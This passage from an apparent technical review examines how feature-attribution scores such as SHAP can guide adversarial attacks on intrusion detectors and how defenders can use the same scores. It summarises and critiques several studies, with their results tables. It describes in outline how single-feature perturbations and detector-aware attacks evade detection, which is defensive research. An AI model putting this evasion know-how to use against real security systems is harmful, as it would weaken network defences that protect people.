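- **Cost:** the same total number of model evaluations for every attack, including those used for explanations, with results at several totals.
- **Tuning:** the same number of trial settings for every attack, chosen for valid success on separate records.
- **Validity:** one program that checks every final record against all the constraints and the budget.

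The comparison should pair the results by recording which attacks succeeded on each flow. If two attacks have different outcomes on 100 of 1,000 flows, the 95% margin of error for the difference in their success rates is about 2 percentage points. The invented rates of 57% for SHAP and 56% for the gradient ranking would then count as a tie.

Paired results would also show whether the attacks fool the detector on different flows. An attack with a 57% success rate and another with 64% could together succeed on anywhere from 64% to 100% of the flows. A guided attack that succeeds less often than PGD overall might therefore still be worth running on the flows where PGD fails, if it succeeds on more of them than extra PGD restarts would with the same amount of computation.

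## How defenders can use the same scores

Defenders can explain their own model's predictions without query limits. They can use the scores to look for altered inputs or to train a model that is harder to fool. They must also decide which explanations outsiders may see.

### Detecting altered inputs

Attribution scores often change a lot when an attack alters an input. This makes an old ranking less useful to an attacker, but it can help a defender detect the attack. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) computed SHAP values for the internal layers of image classifiers and used them to train a second network to distinguish normal images from adversarial ones.

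Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, apply a similar idea to traffic from connected devices such as sensors and smart appliances. They use CIC-IoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from 105 devices, with 39 features per flow. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network to label flows benign or malicious.
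2. Compute SHAP values for unaltered malicious flows. Each flow's list of 39 scores is its fingerprint.
3. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, on these fingerprints. It should rebuild familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly.
4. Flag any flow whose fingerprint has a rebuilding error above 0.02, the 99th percentile for unaltered validation flows.

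The researchers tested the method on 10,000 unaltered flows and on 10,000 flows altered by each of three attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool). They compared it with a detector of the same design trained on FGSM examples.

| Errors per 10,000 flows | SHAP fingerprints | Detector trained on FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered flows flagged | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM flows missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD flows missed | 0 | 790 |
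| DeepFool flows missed | 96 | 3,351 |

All three attacks follow gradients. Sharma and colleagues did not try an explanation-guided attack, and it is hard to predict how one would do. Changing one feature might disturb the fingerprint less than FGSM does, since FGSM changes nearly all the features, but it might disturb the fingerprint more if that feature has the highest score.

The low error counts may also have a simpler cause. SHAP values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Suppose the average output for "malicious" is 0.6.

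| Flow | Output | Sum of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, unaltered | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Malicious, altered to evade | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Benign | 0.02 | −0.58 |

An autoencoder trained only on malicious fingerprints could flag an altered flow just because the classifier now labels it benign, and it might then flag benign flows too. The paper describes taking fingerprints only from malicious flows. If this also applies to the 10,000 unaltered test flows, none of the 45 false alarms came from benign traffic. In use, the detector would have to separate altered malicious flows from benign ones, since the classifier labels both benign.

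The study needs a test on benign flows and a comparison with an autoencoder trained on the raw features. Only a norm budget constrained the attacks, so many altered flows may have looked odd enough to detect without SHAP.

Even the published false alarm rate could be a burden for defenders. Among a million unaltered flows and 100 altered by FGSM, the detector would raise about 4,500 false alarms and 99 correct ones. It would also have to explain every flow. In timings by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, their rule-aware versions of DeepLIFT and SHAP took 6.7 milliseconds and 0.25 to 2 seconds per explanation, respectively. At those speeds, a million explanations computed one after another would take about two hours with DeepLIFT and at least 69 hours with SHAP.

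*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee for classifiers that take a vote among predictions, each made from a random group of features. An attacker can change only the votes of groups that contain an altered feature. Suppose there are four features, $a$ to $d$, and each of the six possible pairs has one vote. At first only the pair $(b, c)$ votes "benign". The attacker alters $a$, all three pairs containing $a$ switch, and "benign" wins by four votes to two. Feature $a$ appears in three of the winning pairs, $b$ and $c$ in two each, and $d$ in one, so counting appearances ranks the altered feature first.

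Given a limit on how many features the attacker can change, the method calculates the minimum number of altered features that must appear among the top-scored ones. This minimum holds even if the attacker tries to preserve the explanation. It helps an analyst who already suspects a flow, but it does not identify suspicious flows, because unaltered flows have top-scored features too. For ordinary detectors, the scores are a weaker guide to what an attacker altered. In the audit by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, altered features had an average rank of 73.0 with LIME and 41.2 with its rule-aware version.

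### Attackers who adapt to the detector

An attacker who knows about a detector can look for inputs that fool both it and the classifier. Fewer perturbations fool both than fool the classifier alone, but some may remain. Sharma and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the classifier, but none of their attacks is designed to evade the autoencoder. Their detection rates therefore apply only to attackers who ignore it.

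Exact SHAP values cannot all stay the same when the prediction changes, because their sum must change with it. But an attacker only needs the new values to resemble those of a benign flow.

A fair test would give the attacker knowledge of the detector and count an attack as successful only if the altered record fools the classifier, satisfies the domain constraints and escapes detection.

### Training with explanations

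Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to a model's training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine it with penalties on the model's explanations. Their training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{egl}} + L_{\text{reg}}$$

- $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss.
- $L_{\text{adv}}$ compares each image with a version altered by PGD. It penalises differences between the two predictions and, with a weight of 0.2, between the two explanations.
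- $L_{\text{egl}}$ penalises explanations that differ from a guide map, which is simply the image converted to greyscale.
- $L_{\text{reg}}$ blends two images of the same class. The model should label the blend correctly, and its explanation should match a blend of the two original explanations. This term also favours explanations that highlight less of the image.

The explanations come from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to produce a heat map of influential regions. They affect the loss but not which pixels are attacked, so the model never trains against an explanation-guided attack.

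Chen and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of photographs, using PGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.02. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Dataset | Best of seven other methods | Without the guide map | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 77.43 | 97.34 | 98.23 |
| LabelMe | 7.31 | 55.66 | 55.66 |
| SUN09 | 12.38 | 55.23 | 52.19 |
| VOC2007 | 15.55 | 47.59 | 45.18 |
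| Location 38 | 41.93 | 54.33 | 54.52 |
| Location 43 | 18.42 | 49.60 | 48.34 |
| Location 46 | 3.83 | 42.82 | 42.40 |
| Location 100 | 24.01 | 62.40 | 55.27 |

The full method far outperforms the alternatives, and most of its robustness comes from $L_{\text{adv}}$. Without that term, accuracy is between 4% and 36% on the seven datasets other than Caltech101. The guide map does not explain the advantage, since removing it raises the average from 56.5% to 58.1%. $L_{\text{adv}}$ also compares explanations, but the researchers did not remove that comparison alone, so its contribution is unknown.

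The guide map was also supposed to improve the explanations. One measure of their quality is how far the predicted probability falls when the highlighted regions are removed. By this measure, the guide map improved the explanations on four datasets and worsened them on the other four.

Defenders would have to replace much of the method to use it on flow records. A flow has no greyscale version, and blending two valid flows can produce a record with the wrong packet rate, as halving a perturbation did.

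*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) comes closer to training on attribution-guided examples. It covers malware, credit risk and spam, and one version of its method uses SHAP values to limit how far PGD may move each feature during training. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) takes the opposite approach for images, leaving the important features intact and altering the rest. This should help the model keep using informative features, but a guided attack would target the features that training left unaltered.

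Defenders can also use importance scores to choose which features to remove. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested four ways of reducing the number of features against universal perturbations and two kinds of attack on training data. Permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance drops when one feature's values are shuffled, was one of the two most consistently helpful methods.

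El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that they could use a rule-aware SHAP ranking to remove 85.3% of a detector's inputs, with a median drop of 0.68 points in F1 score. They did not test whether the smaller models were harder to attack. Selecting features by rank may also keep one that an attacker can exploit, such as the fourth packet's TTL in the study by Mangiacapre and colleagues. Defenders should therefore check whether a top-ranked feature reflects real malicious behaviour or a quirk of the dataset.

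### What outsiders gain from explanations

*Minimal but Lethal* (Siqueira, Lui and colleagues, 2025) tested a guided attack on a healthcare intrusion detector. The dataset combines 35 network features with 8 body measurements, such as heart rate, from a simulated patient-monitoring system. The detector is an XGBoost model that recognises data alteration and spoofing attacks.

They used Okada and colleagues' method to choose one feature for each kind of attack, then added the same amount to that feature in every malicious test record of that kind.

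| Malicious records missed | Data alteration | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2 of 196 | 66 of 240 |
| One feature chosen with SHAP | 196 of 196 | 205 of 240 |
| HopSkipJump | 196 of 196 | 240 of 240 |

HopSkipJump succeeded at least as often as the guided attack both times. The guided attack's advantage is that it changed only one feature, while HopSkipJump changed all of them. The paper's text reports 93% evasion for spoofing, but the 205 records in its results come to 85%.

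The SHAP ranking was only a rough guide. For data alteration, changing the second-ranked feature by any amount tested had no effect, while changing the third-ranked one cut the F1 score from 99% to 8%. The chosen feature, SrcLoad, is the rate at which the source sends data. The dataset also lists bytes sent and duration, so changing the rate alone should make a record inconsistent.

In this scenario an insider leaks the model and its training data, so hiding explanations would not have stopped the attack. Siqueira and colleagues recommend filtering explanation outputs, among other defences, but don't test any of them.

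An explanation's value to an outsider who can only query the model depends on its type. Quan and colleagues needed a tenth as many queries when they used gradient-based explanations, but Magara and colleagues copied a model no better with feature rankings than with random choices. A counterfactual explanation may reveal even more than a gradient, because it shows a changed record that gets the other label.

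Withholding explanations doesn't prevent an outsider from computing approximate ones. Siqueira and colleagues describe MEAttack, which trains a local model and uses explanations to guide its changes. It reportedly needed 2.6 to 4.2 times fewer queries than AutoZOOM, another black-box attack. An outsider can also attack without explanations, as Square Attack does. Limiting queries would hinder all of these methods, while hiding explanations hinders only attackers who depend on them.

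Analysts have a stronger claim to see explanations. El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite studies in which practitioners found explanations worth using only if they helped verify and investigate alerts. Analysts usually work for the defender, so an intrusion detection system can show full explanations to them and none to outsiders. Lending is harder, because a rejected applicant may be owed a reason. A lender could name the main factors without publishing gradients or exact thresholds. Adding noise to the scores would also give an attacker less information, but it could mislead the applicant or analyst.

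### Rejecting impossible records

A defender can also reject any record that breaks a domain constraint, without computing attribution scores. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned constraints from NSL-KDD and a phishing dataset, each reduced to about ten features. Up to 82% of PGD's adversarial examples broke at least one constraint.

Their own attack, which uses a gradient saliency map to change one feature per step, was much harder to catch. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and a solver could repair almost all of them. Constraint checks may therefore work least well against attacks that change few features, as guided attacks usually do.

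Rules learned from the training sets also wrongly rejected 1.7% of the NSL-KDD test records and 0.45% of the phishing ones. At 1.7%, a system would discard 17,000 of every million genuine flows. Checks based on known formulas avoid this problem if they allow for rounding and for faults in the feature-extraction software.

Detection also depends on which formulas the defender checks. If PX-UAP, the universal attack by Zhang and colleagues, recomputes packet rates correctly for each flow, a check on those rates should not catch it. But comparing the two duplicate columns for average forward packet length would expose many of its records.

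In a working intrusion detection system, however, the defender's own software calculates the features from the packets an attacker sends, so the rate always matches the packet count and duration. The constraints still protect the system because no traffic can produce a record that violates them, but that also leaves no impossible records to reject. Rejection is more useful when outsiders supply the values themselves, as in a loan application that lists more open accounts than total accounts.

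*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* adds artificial constraints as a defence. It uses approximate Shapley values to find the most important modifiable features and groups them in pairs. For each pair, it creates a new feature that is 1 if exactly one of the two is at or above its training average, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who moves one feature across its average must also flip the new feature. The table shows how often MOEVA, the evolutionary attack, succeeded against this defence, against retraining on its own valid examples, and against both together.

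| Data and model | No defence | Retraining | Added constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, neural network | 97.48% | 82.00% | 80.43% | 77.43% |
| Credit, random forest | 41.51% | 3.90% | 19.73% | 0.77% |
| Botnet, neural network | 100% | 0.8% | 0% | not tested |
| Botnet, random forest | 5.41% | 4.67% | 6.63% | 4.67% |
| Phishing, random forest | 31.89% | 22.14% | 20.99% | 15.94% |

The attacker in these tests knows about the added constraints, which makes the results more convincing. But a real defender would compute the new features from the record, so an attacker would never have to set them, and flipping one would use none of the attacker's budget. If the experiment's $L_2$ budget includes them, each flip uses a full unit, and some of the apparent protection comes from counting those flips. Repeating the attack with the new features recomputed automatically and left out of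 the budget would show how much protection remains.
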